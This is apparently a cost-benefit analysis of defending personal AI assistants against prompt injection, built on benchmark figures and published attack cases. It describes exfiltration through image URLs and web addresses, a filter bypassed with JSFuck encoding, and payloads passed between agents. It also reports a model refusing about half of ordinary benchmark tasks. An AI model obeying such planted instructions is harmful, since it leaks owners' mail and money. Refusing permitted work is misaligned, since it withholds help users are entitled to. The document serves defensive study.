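A thief who gets into logged-in accounts may take more. If Javelin's figure of $2,500 is the amount stolen and refunds cover three-quarters of it, the victim loses $625 plus $510 worth of time, or about $1,100. If the bank treats the assistant's actions as authorised and refunds nothing, the victim loses about $3,000, including the time.

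The table gives a low, middle and high loss per successful attack. The middle figure is a rough mean, so most victims would lose less than that. The high figures exclude life-changing losses. For the freelancer, those are losses above $15,000, which we assume is three months' income.

| Permission | Ordinary user | Freelancer | Exposed person | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | $30 / $500 / $5,000 | $50 / $1,000 / $10,000 | $500 / $5,000 / $50,000 | Ordinary user's middle figure: Harrell and Thompson, Sando and an illustrative privacy price. Rest illustrative |
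| Use logged-in sites | $30 / $1,000 / $10,000 | $30 / $1,000 / $10,000 | $500 / $10,000 / $50,000 | Middle figures for the first two people: Javelin, Sando and Harrell and Thompson. Rest illustrative |
| Send mail | Not allowed | $100 / $2,000 / $15,000 | Not allowed | Illustrative |
| Pay | Not allowed | $400 / $5,000 / $15,000 | Not allowed | Low figure: median for email fraud from Experian. Rest illustrative |
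| Delete mail or files | $0 / $100 / $2,000 | $0 / $500 / $10,000 | $0 / $500 / $5,000 | Illustrative |

The rows overlap because a thief who reads a reset link in the owner's email may then use a logged-in site. Adding the rows up would therefore count some losses twice. It is simpler to use the row with the highest middle figure among the permissions a payload could realistically exploit. For an ordinary user who stays logged in to her bank, that figure is $1,000 instead of $500. If her assistant obeys 0.5 percent of mass payloads, her expected yearly loss from mass email is then about $3.65 instead of $1.80.

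The exposed person's figures are higher because her attacker knows what would hurt her and will look for it. A former partner who reads her mail may learn her new address, which a thief would ignore.

The amount a user could lose also changes over time. Someone buying a house may have her life savings in one account and be expecting emailed payment instructions, as the couple with the $449,000 transfer presumably were. The figures for an ordinary user are far too low for her during those few weeks.

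## What each defence costs and how much risk it removes

The translator can reduce her expected loss by lowering any of the four quantities in the loss formula: how often her assistant reads a payload, how often it obeys, how often nothing stops the action, and how much she then loses. Halving any one halves the expected loss from a given class of attack. Defences usually take up her time and make the assistant less useful, rather than costing money.

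Testers measure usefulness as the share of ordinary tasks that an assistant completes. Suppose the assistant saves the translator 50 hours a year, worth $1,500 at the $30 an hour used earlier. If a defence makes it fail a tenth of the tasks it used to complete, she has to do those tasks herself, which costs her about $150 a year. Several of the tests below use AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated email, banking, Slack and travel accounts, with payloads planted in what the assistant reads.

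### Filters

A filter can delete a message before the assistant reads it, which lowers the number of attacks the assistant encounters. It can also scan text on its way to the model and block anything suspicious, which lowers the chance that the assistant follows malicious instructions.

Filters work well against payloads their makers have seen. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes a test of a filter called PIGuard with the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. A standard set of attacks succeeded less than 10 percent of the time without the filter and never with it. But PIGuard also blocked harmless material, and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 89.5 to 54.4 percent. This is a loss of 39 percent of the assistant's useful work, worth about $590 a year to the translator. When the researchers generated new attacks against the filter, 8.2 percent succeeded, a higher rate than the standard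 attacks reached without the filter.

Some simple defences can help an assistant complete its task during an attack. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, now an old model, completed 60.9 percent of tasks while under attack with no defence. A detector lowered that figure to 32.0 percent, while marking the untrusted text raised it to 66.2 percent and repeating the user's request after that text raised it to 69.9 percent. These figures measure completed tasks, not blocked attacks, so they don't show which defence was safest.

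A filter also has to act in time. In Salt Labs' test, Manus flagged a hidden prompt, but according to TechRadar it had already begun to follow the instructions when a security mechanism recognised the action as dangerous and interrupted it. The researchers tried Base64, a common way of encoding text, before getting past the mechanism with JSFuck. Their program was harmless, but if it had sent the owner's mail to a stranger, the warning would have come too late to prevent the leak. In the formula, a late warning may reduce the loss a little, because the owner can change her passwords sooner, but it doesn't reduce the chance that the attack succeeds.

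Against criminals who copy stock phrases, a filter that catches 95 percent of attacks would cut the ordinary user's expected loss from mass email from $7.30 to 37 cents a year. Willison argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that 95 percent is "very much a failing grade" in web security because an attacker will look for the other 5 percent, and he is right about attackers who can test payloads against the same filter.

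### Trained models and narrower requests

Training lowers the chance that the assistant obeys instructions an attacker has planted in an email or web page. The owner gets this benefit by choosing a well-trained model, which may cost nothing extra or may require a more expensive subscription.

Training may also make a model refuse legitimate work. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks with no payload present. They suspect that the model recognised a test built around attacks and became cautious, so the refusal rate in a real mailbox is probably much lower.

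No amount of training has yet guaranteed that a model will resist attack. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which attackers got past a combination of two training methods every time. The attackers also defeated, with similar ease, 12 other defences that rely on a model's judgement. Newer models have done much better against the adaptive attackers their makers built, so 100 percent is a poor estimate of how often attacks on them succeed. The study is still a good reason not to treat a low measured rate as the most an expert could achieve.

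The owner can also make the assistant less likely to obey hidden instructions by making specific requests. OpenAI warns that a request such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed" makes it easier for hidden text to mislead the model. The banking tests in *AutoDojo* support this advice. Attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7 percent of the time when the request left the choice of action most open and 13.9 percent when it specified everything. The model is old and the tasks differed in other ways, so the gap won't be exactly the same in other settings. Writing a specific request takes only a few extra seconds, but that isn't an option for someone whose assistant sorts her mail while she sleeps.

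### Confirmation steps

A confirmation step lowers the chance that nothing stops the action. Its cost is easy to calculate. Ten confirmations a day at five seconds each take

10 × 5 × 365 = 18,250 seconds, or about five hours a year

At $30 an hour, that time costs about $150. OpenAI also describes a stricter version, Watch Mode, in which the agent works on a sensitive site only while the user keeps the tab open. Watching two such tasks a week, at two minutes each, would take about three and a half hours a year and cost $104, in addition to any confirmations.

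The benefit depends on how many hostile actions the owner rejects. If half of them would otherwise succeed and she rejects nine out of ten, the ordinary user's expected loss from mass email falls from $7.30 to $0.73. If she approves everything, the loss stays at $7.30.

To find out which of these is closer to the truth, researchers would need to measure the share of hostile requests that people approve after weeks of harmless ones. A product's overall approval rate wouldn't help, because nearly all requests are legitimate and even a careful owner would approve nearly all of them, as a careless one would.

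People will probably stop reading confirmation requests carefully. With the earlier illustrative figures of 1.46 encounters a year and 2 percent obedience, a hostile request would reach the ordinary user about once in 34 years. At ten confirmations a day, she would have answered about 125,000 harmless ones by then. Kolluri and colleagues cite earlier research on confirmation fatigue, in which frequent security prompts lead people to approve actions without careful thought. Experts can also make mistakes when tired. Willison, in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), mentions that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

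Fewer requests would therefore save the translator time and probably make her answer each one more carefully. She could require confirmation for payments and for messages to people she has never written to, and let the assistant label and archive mail without asking. At two confirmations a day, the cost falls to $30 a year. Each request to send an email also has to show the recipient, the attachments and where the recipient's address came from, because the email is hard to judge without them.

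### Logged-out browsing and site lists

An assistant that browses without the user's logins can't open her mailbox or bank account, whatever instructions a web page contains. This mainly reduces the loss from an attack. In the Comet audit, it would have reduced the loss to almost nothing, because the redirect to Gmail would have led to a sign-in page. OpenAI recommended logged-out browsing for tasks such as holiday research and built a logged-out mode into its Atlas browser.

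The translator could compare printers just as well this way. The assistant couldn't fetch her electricity bill, so she would have to do that herself or log in to that one site for that task. The defence also doesn't protect her email if the assistant has a separate connection to it, because closing the browser session doesn't close that connection.

A site allowlist limits the assistant to approved addresses. Restricting which sites it can read reduces how often it encounters malicious content, and restricting where it can send data makes data theft less likely to succeed. Restrictions on sending have failed when an approved domain included pages that strangers could control.

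PromptArmor, a security company, showed that an assistant can leak data even when it loads images only from approved sites. It tested Superhuman, an email program whose assistant could show images from Google Docs in its answers. Malicious instructions in an unopened email made the assistant write an image address that was really a completed Google form, and loading the image submitted the form to the attacker. One answer leaked the full text of several sensitive emails, and another test leaked parts of more than 40. Willison reports in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* that Superhuman fixed the flaw. He describes a similar weakness in ChatGPT's list of approved sites in *The Summer of Johann*. The list included a Microsoft storage domain where anyone can open an account and record the requests that arrive.

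A tighter rule restricts where the assistant gets the web addresses it opens. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives the example of a travel assistant that may open only addresses returned by trusted sources, never ones it has constructed itself. This would have blocked the last step of the Comet attack, in which the assistant wrote the stolen mail into a web address. Ordinary owners usually can't set such a rule themselves, so they depend on the product's maker.

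### Spending limits, separate accounts and removed permissions

A spending limit reduces the loss even if nobody recognises the attack. Suppose the freelancer opens a separate bank account for her assistant and keeps no more than $500 in it. A false invoice that would have cost her $5,000 now costs at most $500. Moving money into the account takes her, say, five minutes a week, or about $130 worth of her time a year.

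The spending limit reduces her total risk by less than it might seem, because the assistant can still send email to her clients. The earlier estimate for misuse of that permission was $2,000. With the original probabilities, her expected loss from mass email falls from $73 to about $29 a year, and a lower spending limit wouldn't reduce it further.

If she removed the payment permission entirely, the estimate would fall to the same $29. Paying ten invoices a month by hand, at three minutes each, would take her six hours a year, worth $180. In this example, the limited account gives almost the same protection for $50 less. The comparison changes if she has few invoices or would find it hard to arrange an account without an overdraft.

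The limit has to be set somewhere the assistant can't change it, such as at the bank. It also has to cover every way of paying, including through a shop's own assistant, as the Atlas test showed.

A separate mailbox works the same way. The translator can give the assistant its own address and forward only the messages she wants it to handle, so a payload can't reach ten years of private mail. Forwarding ten messages a day at five seconds each costs $150 a year, the same as ten confirmations a day. Unlike the confirmations, the separate mailbox still protects her on days when she isn't paying attention.

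Separate accounts also let the translator give the assistant narrower rights than her own. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid login may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorised to do there. If the assistant uses the translator's login, the service will usually let it do everything she can. A separate read-only login would let the service block any other action.

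None of these measures has a published success rate comparable to those for filters. They hardly need one for the action they prevent, because an assistant with no access to money can't spend it. The separation still needs checking, though. For example, the new mailbox might be able to reset the old one's password.

### Withholding one capability

Users can also apply Willison's "lethal trifecta" test when choosing an assistant's permissions. He advises those who combine tools from different makers not to give an assistant private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out all at once, because no single maker can protect them from the combination.

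Meta turned this into the "Agents Rule of Two". Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

Property C is broader than Willison's third condition. It includes deleting files and changing settings, so the rule also covers attacks that do not steal data. An agent that needs all three properties may still operate under supervision, such as human approval.

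Meta applies the rule to an email assistant, which shows how expensive it is.

| What the owner withholds | How she does it | What she loses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: strangers' text | The assistant reads mail only from chosen senders | Help with enquiries from new clients | An attacker hijacks a chosen sender's account |
| B: private data | The assistant works without her mailbox or logins | Almost everything an email assistant is for | It repeats false information from a web page |
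| C: actions and messages | It drafts, and she approves each message to anyone not on a trusted list | Unattended replies, bookings and payments | It gives her a misleading summary |

For most people, the third row is the only practical choice. Meta's example of the second is an assistant in a test environment, and a translator needs to read messages from strangers to get new clients. Withholding C also means blocking the less obvious ways that data can leave. Willison's examples include loading an image and offering the user a link to click.

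Meta says the rule isn't enough to prevent less serious results of prompt injection, such as false information in an answer. A false answer could still be serious for the translator, who might pay a fake invoice because her assistant called it genuine.

Meta allows an agent to change its combination of properties during a session. For example, it might research a trip on the web without access to private data, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens the user's files. The switch must be one-way, because text from the web could still be affecting the agent when it reads the private data.

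### CaMeL on one email

The rule forces a choice because the same model reads strangers' text and decides what to do. In 2023, Willison proposed splitting the work between two models so that the one choosing the actions never receives that text. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, also records where every piece of data came from.

Willison explains it with a request that the translator might make: find Bob's address in my last email, and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL handles it like this:

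1. A planning model reads the request and nothing else. It writes a short program that fetches the last email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it with a tag recording that it came from an untrusted source. The planning model doesn't see it.
3. A reading model, which has no tools, looks for Bob's address in the email. It has to return something in the form of an email address, and the interpreter gives that address the same untrusted tag.
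4. Before sending, the interpreter checks a rule that allows messages only to trusted recipients. If the address is on the translator's list, the reminder goes out. If it isn't, the interpreter can ask her to approve it.

Suppose the email contains an instruction to forward every invoice to a thief. The reading model may try to follow it, but it can't forward anything. The planning model could add a forwarding step, but it never receives the instruction.

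A cleverer payload gives the thief's address as Bob's new one. The program's steps are all still correct, but the recipient is wrong. This attack defeats Willison's original two-model design, and CaMeL's tags and rules are meant to catch it. In this example the thief would get only a meeting reminder, but if the translator had asked the assistant to send Bob a contract, the thief would get that instead.

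Someone also has to write and maintain the rules. If every new client triggers an approval request, the translator has to confirm actions again, though less often. CaMeL protects actions better than information, so the reading model can still give her a false summary of the email.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check before the program runs. The check examines the possible paths through the program and rejects a plan that would, for example, message an untrusted recipient. This avoids running half a task before a rule stops it, and the planning model can use the reason for the rejection to write a better plan. The check is conservative, so it may also reject some safe plans.

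### How many tasks still get done

Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. Kolluri and colleagues say defences of this kind have reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30 percent. Newer results from Peters-Gill and colleagues suggest that the effect depends heavily on the model.

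The researchers tested systems in which one agent delegates work to others, such as an email agent and a calendar agent. MultiAgentDojo is their version of AgentDojo for such systems, and AssetOpsBench contains industrial maintenance tasks. Each figure has a margin of error of roughly 6 to 10 percentage points.

| Model and test | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
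| GPT-5.5, MultiAgentDojo | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5, MultiAgentDojo, without refused tasks | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4.1, MultiAgentDojo | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.5, AssetOpsBench | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| Claude Fable 5, AssetOpsBench | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% |

MultiAgentDojo is closer to the translator's work. Based on its results, using CaMeL with GPT-5.5 would mean losing 15 percent of the assistant's useful work, worth about $230 a year to her. With Fable 5 she would lose 7 percent, worth about $110, and with GPT-4.1 she would lose half.

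Most failures happened because the planning model had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. "Send Bob a reminder" is easy to plan in advance, but "Do what the client asks in this email" is hard because the plan depends on text the model isn't allowed to read.

Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 percent with it. But among the newest models, the same attacks without CaMeL succeeded only 1.5 percent of the time against Fable 5 and never in 949 attempts against GPT-5.5. CaMeL reduced GPT-5.5's task completion by 13 percentage points, with no measured security gain against these known payloads. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5 may still be vulnerable to better attacks than those in the benchmark. CaMeL's main advantage is against payloads that nobody has written yet, which a benchmark can't measure.

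The remaining 0.2 percent came from agents passing text to one another. In a separate demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, and the applicant database contained a payload. The coordinating agent included the summary and its payload in its instructions to the messaging agent. That agent treated the instructions as its user's words and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider, even though all three agents ran CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL, the improved version, passes instructions and data separately. It stopped every attack in the benchmark, but most models completed even fewer tasks.

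*SPA* (2026), which tracks data in a similar way, makes a plan before reading anything. Planning first was enough to stop all but four of 949 attacks. Adding rules about untrusted data stopped the last four but cut task completion from 53.0 to 29.0 percent, mainly because the rules rejected many harmless plans. The rules seem worth adding only if those four attacks could do exceptional damage.

*APPA* (2026) describes a later system that looks for a permitted way to continue when a rule blocks a step, instead of abandoning the task. The system completed between 64.2 and 91 percent of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. Its tests used simulated business workflows and a different security benchmark from CaMeL's, so the 91 percent doesn't show that it outperforms CaMeL.

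Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, argue that earlier comparisons were unfair because the protected agent had to work without any approvals while the unprotected one could act freely. They therefore counted the approvals that agents using OpenAI's o3-mini needed to complete AgentDojo's tasks. An ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48. FIDES, an earlier Microsoft system that asks only when an action would break a rule, needed about 19 and completed a similar share of tasks. If the translator's confirmations fell in the same proportion, from ten a day to four, they would cost her about $60 a year instead of $150.

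PRUDENTIA, the researchers' own system, gives the planning model the rules so that it can avoid breaking them. With no user approvals, it completed 59.1 percent of tasks, compared with 50.1 percent for FIDES and 24.3 percent for the ordinary agent. It can also prompt the user to vouch for a whole document. If an email lists ten jobs, she can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. This saves time but makes a careless approval much more dangerous, because the assistant then treats everything in the email as trustworthy.

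Protection doesn't always reduce usefulness. In tests on simulated Reddit and GitLab pages, hidden text diverted ordinary agents 15 to 61 percent of the time, depending on the model and site. PRUDENTIA blocked every attack without asking for approval. It also completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agents in every comparison, because the hidden text couldn't divert it. The tasks were simple, such as posting a comment, and none depended on text written by a stranger.

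An individual user can't easily add any of this to an existing assistant. In June 2025, Willison said that CaMeL was no help to users who connect tools themselves. The translator has to wait for a product that includes CaMeL, or get some of the benefit by withholding permissions from their current assistant.

### Defences against an attacker who adapts

Removing permissions, withholding logins and setting bank limits restrict the assistant however a payload is worded. An attacker can't get around them by rewriting the payload and has to find another route, such as an approved site where he can post or a second assistant with fewer restrictions. Filters and model training stop most known payloads, and training has also made new ones harder to write. But both depend on the payload's wording, so an attacker with time and a copy of the product can keep looking for a version that gets through.

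CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on wording either, as long as its software and rules are correct. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that its interpreter can lose track of how some pieces of data are connected, so a value influenced by a stranger may stay tagged as trusted. A programmer can fix such a fault, but nobody can list every sentence that might mislead a model.

Confirmation steps depend on the owner noticing fraudulent requests. An adaptive attacker can make a fraudulent payment look like one she expects and send the request when she is busy.

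The costs below use the illustrative figures above. They leave out the price of products and the time it takes to set them up.

| Defence | What it lowers | Effect | Yearly cost | Against an adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter (PIGuard) | Chance of obeying | Under 10% to 0% on known attacks | About $590 in lost work | Weak: 8.2% succeeded |
| Better-trained model | Chance of obeying | 27% to 8.5% within 15 attempts (Sol to Astra) | Little or nothing | Helps, without a guarantee |
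| Specific requests | Chance of obeying | 66.7% to 13.9% on an old model | A few seconds each | Helps, without a guarantee |
| Ten confirmations a day | Chance that nothing stops the action | Tenfold if she rejects nine in ten hostile actions, none if she approves all | $150 | Depends on her attention |
| Logged-out browsing | Loss | Removes access to accounts through the browser | Tasks that need a login | Holds |
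| Site allowlist | Encounters, or chance that nothing stops the action | Not measured | Tasks on other sites | Fails if he can use an approved site |
| Separate account with $500 | Loss | $5,000 to $500 per false payment | $130 | Holds up to the limit |
| No payment permission | Loss | Removes payments by the assistant | $180 | Holds if no other route can pay |
| Separate mailbox | Loss | Exposes only forwarded mail | $150 | Holds if the mailboxes are truly separate |
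| Approval for all messages and actions (withholding C) | Chance that nothing stops the action | Stops unattended theft and changes | Unattended work, plus confirmations | Holds, except where he fools the owner |
| CaMeL | Chance that nothing stops the action | 12.9% to 0.2%, average of five models | $110 to $230 with the newest models tested | Holds if the software and rules are correct |

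## How much defence the estimated risk justifies

Ten confirmations a day cost the translator about $150 a year in time. That is a good price for avoiding a loss of $1,000 and a bad one for avoiding a loss of $20. She should adopt a defence when

expected yearly loss without it − expected yearly loss with it > its full yearly cost

The full cost includes her time, any subscription, and the work the assistant can no longer do.

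### Judging each defence against those already in place

She has to calculate both losses in the rule with her existing defences in place. Suppose her expected loss is $100 a year, and a filter and a confirmation step would each halve it for $30 a year. Whichever she adopts first saves $50 a year. The other would then save only $25, which is less than it costs, so she should adopt only one.

Multiplying the effects like this assumes that the defences are independent. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) makes the same assumption, calculating an attack's chance of success by multiplying its chances of getting past each protection. A filter and a well-trained model are probably not independent, because a new wording that gets past one may get past the other, so adding the filter saves even less. Other pairs of defences save more together than multiplying their separate effects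 suggests. If two routes lead to the same loss, closing one may save nothing because the attacker uses the other, while closing both saves a lot.

*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) applies the rule to an imaginary company that would lose $100 million if someone breached a database. The chance of a breach is 20 percent, so the expected loss is $20 million. On the article's assumptions, the first $1 million of spending halves that chance and so cuts the expected loss by $10 million. The second, third and fourth million cut it by about $3.3 million, $1.7 million and $1 million. The company stops there because a fifth million would save less than it costs.

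### The Gordon–Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked whether there is a general limit to such spending. Their model describes a firm protecting one set of information:

- λ is the loss if someone breaches it.
- t is the probability that someone attacks.
- v is the vulnerability, the probability that an attack succeeds with the present protection.
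- z is the amount of extra spending.
- S(z, v) is the probability that an attack succeeds after the firm has spent z.

They write L for t × λ, so the expected loss before any extra spending is vL. The firm chooses z to make this as large as possible:

[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

For the translator, v would be the chance that her assistant obeys a payload multiplied by the chance that nothing stops the action.

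The model assumes that every extra dollar spent on security lowers the chance of a breach, but by less than the dollar before it. Enough spending can bring that chance as close to zero as the firm likes, but never to zero. The model also assumes that new protection has no fixed cost and that the firm is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about averages. Under these conditions, the firm should stop spending when one more dollar would reduce its average losses by exactly one dollar.

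How much it has spent by then depends on the shape of S. Gordon and Loeb worked out the answer for two classes of function:

S = v ÷ (αz + 1)^β  and  S = v^(αz + 1)

Here α and β measure how productive the spending is. In both classes, the best amount to spend is always below vL ÷ e, or about 37 percent of the expected loss, and it is often much lower. With the left-hand function and β = 1, the best amount never exceeds 25 percent of the expected loss. An owner who expects to lose $100 and can halve that loss by spending $25 is at this limit, because her next dollar would save slightly less than a dollar.

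Lelarge showed that the limit holds whenever each dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. Let R be the expected loss that remains at the best stopping point. The last dollar saved one dollar, which is a share 1/R of what remained. Earlier dollars removed at least that share each, so the original loss must have been at least R × e^(z/R). It follows that

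z ÷ original loss ≤ (z/R) × e^(−z/R)

The right-hand side reaches its maximum, 1/e, when z equals R.

The best amount to spend can also be zero. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, which uses the right-hand function with L at $400,000, spending is worthwhile only when the vulnerability is between about 10 and 70 percent. Below that range the information is already safe enough, and above it protection costs too much. An owner whose open model obeys most payloads may likewise be better off replacing it than adding filters. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), which models firms that deploy AI, finds that AI-specific defence isn't worth buying until the system's capability multiplied by the possible loss passes a threshold. Beyond that threshold, more capable systems need more defence for the same amount of use.

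### Why 37 percent isn't a law

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the Gordon–Loeb limit to AI agents' actions and concludes that spending on review and other controls should not exceed a third of the expected harm. Gordon and Loeb were more careful and left open whether their limit held for other functions that met their assumptions.

It doesn't. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, considers protection that would remove the risk completely at a cost of b:

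S = v × (1 − z/b)^k, for spending up to b

With k just above 2, the best amount to spend can approach 50 percent of the expected loss. This result still holds when Willemson adjusts the function so that the risk never quite reaches zero, as Gordon and Loeb require. If the function can also be slightly less smooth, k can approach 1 and the best amount can approach 100 percent. Each dollar then removes nearly the same amount of risk until none is left, so a buyer has little reason to stop partway.

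Removing a permission resembles Willemson's case more than Gordon and Loeb's, because it eliminates one kind of loss. Personal defences also can't be bought in small increments. If an owner expects to lose $100 and the only available defence costs $80 and prevents the whole loss, she should buy it. A security budget above 37 percent of the expected loss is a reason to check the calculations, but the decision on each defence should depend on whether it costs less than the loss it is expected to prevent.

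### What a user's time is worth

Most personal defences take time, and people who give security advice tend to treat that time as if it had no value. Herley objected to this in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), where he compared the effort of following common advice with the harm it could prevent.

One example was advice to check web addresses for signs of phishing. Herley put American phishing losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of 180 million adults online, which was less than three minutes' pay at the minimum wage. If 0.37 percent of users fell for phishing each year and each spent ten hours recovering, the average time lost was 2.2 minutes per user. Checking addresses for a minute a day would take each user 365 minutes a year, 164 times as long as it would save even if it prevented every case.

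Herley also calculates that advice that halves the risk should take less than 0.36 seconds a day. But that is the limit for advice that removes the whole risk, so the correct limit for halving it is 0.18 seconds.

He attributes the mismatch to people confusing worst-case harm with average harm. A phishing victim suffers about 270 times the average harm per user, and warnings describe the victim's harm. He also found no evidence that a browser's warning about a faulty security certificate had ever saved anyone, and concluded that practically all such warnings were false alarms.

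The loss figures are old, and Herley assumed that banks refunded most victims, but a refund is less certain when an assistant makes the payment. His averages also cover everyone online, although he recognises that advice works better when it reaches only the people at risk. The calculation therefore has to be done separately for people in different positions.

### The three estimates

The table gives a low, middle and high value for each input, based on the earlier estimates. Each range is meant to contain the true value nine times out of ten. The values are partly judgements and assume a leading closed model.

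| Input | Ordinary user | Freelancer | Exposed person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass payloads read a year | 0.15 / 1.5 / 15 | Same | Same |
| Chance of obeying each | 0.1% / 0.5% / 2.5% | Same | Same |
| Automated tailored payloads read a year | 0.0015 / 0.015 / 0.15 | 0.003 / 0.03 / 0.3 | Same as the ordinary user |
| Chance of obeying each | 0.2% / 2% / 20% | Same | Same |
| Targeted campaigns a year | 0.00001 / 0.0001 / 0.001 | 0.0001 / 0.001 / 0.01 | 0.05 / 0.22 / 1 |
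| Chance that a campaign makes it obey | 2% / 8% / 30% | Same | Same |
| Chance that nothing stops the action | 25% / 50% / 100% | Same | Same |
| Mean loss per success | $330 / $1,000 / $3,000 | $1,700 / $5,000 / $15,000 | Targeted: $3,300 / $10,000 / $30,000. Other attacks: same as the ordinary user |

The mass payloads include those on web pages, which add about 3 percent to the email figure. The loss ranges here cover uncertainty about the mean loss, so they are narrower than the earlier ranges, which covered how much individual victims might lose.

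The ordinary user's middle result for mass payloads is

1.5 × 0.5% × 50% × $1,000 = $3.75 a year

If the inputs varied independently, as in the earlier simulation, 90 percent of results would fall between the low and high results below. The totals assume that the results for the three classes of attack are high or low together, which probably makes the ranges a little too wide.

| Expected yearly loss | Ordinary user | Freelancer | Exposed person |
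|---|---|---|---|
| Mass payloads, middle | $3.75 | $18.75 | $3.75 |
| Automated tailored attacks, middle | $0.15 | $1.50 | $0.15 |
| Targeted attacks, middle | Under 1 cent | $0.20 | $88 |
| Total, low | $0.17 | $0.90 | $8 |
| Total, middle | $3.90 | $20 | $92 |
| Total, high | $88 | $470 | $1,060 |
| **Total, mean** | **$23** | **$126** | **$280** |

The spending rule uses the mean loss, which for the ordinary user is six times the median. It depends heavily on how unsure she is. If she knew the number of mass payloads to within a factor of three instead of ten, her mean loss from them would fall from $22 to about $10.

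### Which defences pass

The ordinary user's expected loss of $23 a year is equivalent to about 45 minutes of her time at $30 an hour, or seven seconds a day. Ten confirmations a day would take more than six times as long. The freelancer and the exposed person can justify more defence, but additional defences soon stop being worthwhile for them too.

Each saving in the table accounts for the defences the same person has already adopted, and is calculated on the assumption that an attacker takes the most damaging route still open.

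| Person | Defence considered | Yearly cost | Yearly saving | On average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Keep bank and shops logged out | $5, once | $12 | Adopt |
| Ordinary user | Two confirmations a day | $30 | At most $12 | Reject |
| Freelancer | Confirm every payment | $15 | $76 | Adopt |
| Freelancer | Transfer limit of $500 at the bank | $26, then $18 | About $0 | Reject |
| Freelancer | Two message confirmations a day | $30 | $25 | Too close to call |
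| Exposed person | Keep sensitive sites logged out | $104 | $140 | Adopt |
| Exposed person | Separate mailbox | $150 | $126 | Reject |

If an ordinary user doesn't want the assistant to use her bank and shopping sites, her best defence is to keep it logged out of them, which takes ten minutes to set up. This lowers the estimated loss from a successful attack from $1,000 to $500, which is the estimate for stolen mail.

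The freelancer pays ten invoices a month. Checking the account number on each takes 15 seconds, which adds up to half an hour a year. If she rejects nine out of ten false payments, the average loss from them falls from $5,000 to $500. An attacker could instead misuse her email account, which would cost her $2,000, so her expected loss falls from $126 to $50.

A transfer limit would have saved the same $76 if she had adopted it first. Once she confirms payments, the limit saves almost nothing on average, because email is now the more damaging route. Confirming messages that go to new people or contain bank details would block most of that route. But an attacker could still copy her mail by making the assistant open a web address, so she would save $25 at a cost of $30. The inputs are too rough for that $5 difference to matter, so she can decide by how much the interruptions annoy her.

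For the exposed person, a separate mailbox would save nothing if she left sensitive sites logged in, because her attacker would use those sites instead. Getting the mailbox and keeping the sites logged out would together save about $266 and cost $254, so she would roughly break even. That cost includes $104 for the time she spends doing two tasks a week on the sites herself. The mailbox figure assumes that the messages she forwards contain a tenth of what could hurt her.

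The PIGuard filter would cost $590 a year in lost work, which isn't worth it for any of the three people even if it stops every attack. CaMeL would cost $110 to $230, which isn't worth it for the ordinary user or the freelancer who confirms payments. It might be worth $110 to the exposed person, if she could buy a product that includes it. On these averages, none of the three should give up the assistant, since it saves about $1,500 worth of time a year.

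### When better information is worth having

The number of mass payloads accounts for about 55 percent of the spread in the ordinary user's main estimate. The chance that the assistant obeys one accounts for 27 percent, the size of the loss for 13 percent, and the chance that nothing stops the action for 5 percent. For the exposed person, how often her enemy will attack accounts for 39 percent of the spread in the estimate for targeted attacks, the largest share. How well her assistant resists a campaign accounts for another 32 percent.

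Better information helps only if it could change a decision. Suppose an ordinary user with default settings could prevent 90 percent of her loss from mass payloads by answering two confirmations a day. They would save her $20 a year on average but cost her $30, so she declines them. They would be worth having if her assistant read more than about six payloads a year. Her range gives roughly a one-in-six chance of that, and in those cases she would gain about $50 a year on average. Knowing the true number is therefore worth about $8 a year to her, or a quarter of an hour of her time. That justifies spending five minutes counting last month's phishing emails, but not an evening reading threat reports.

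The exposed person gains more from learning whether her former partner knows she has an assistant, because the answer could change her expected loss by hundreds of dollars. For someone using an open model, the most useful thing to look up is the model's result in a public injection test.

### Losses a person couldn't bear

One objection to basing spending on the average loss is that a person can lose far more than the average, and some harms can't be undone. A freelancer can go bankrupt even if thousands of people in her position lose nothing. Gordon and Loeb accept this and exclude catastrophic losses from their model, because people will pay more than the average loss to avoid one. They add that the best amount to spend rises with a person's aversion to risk.

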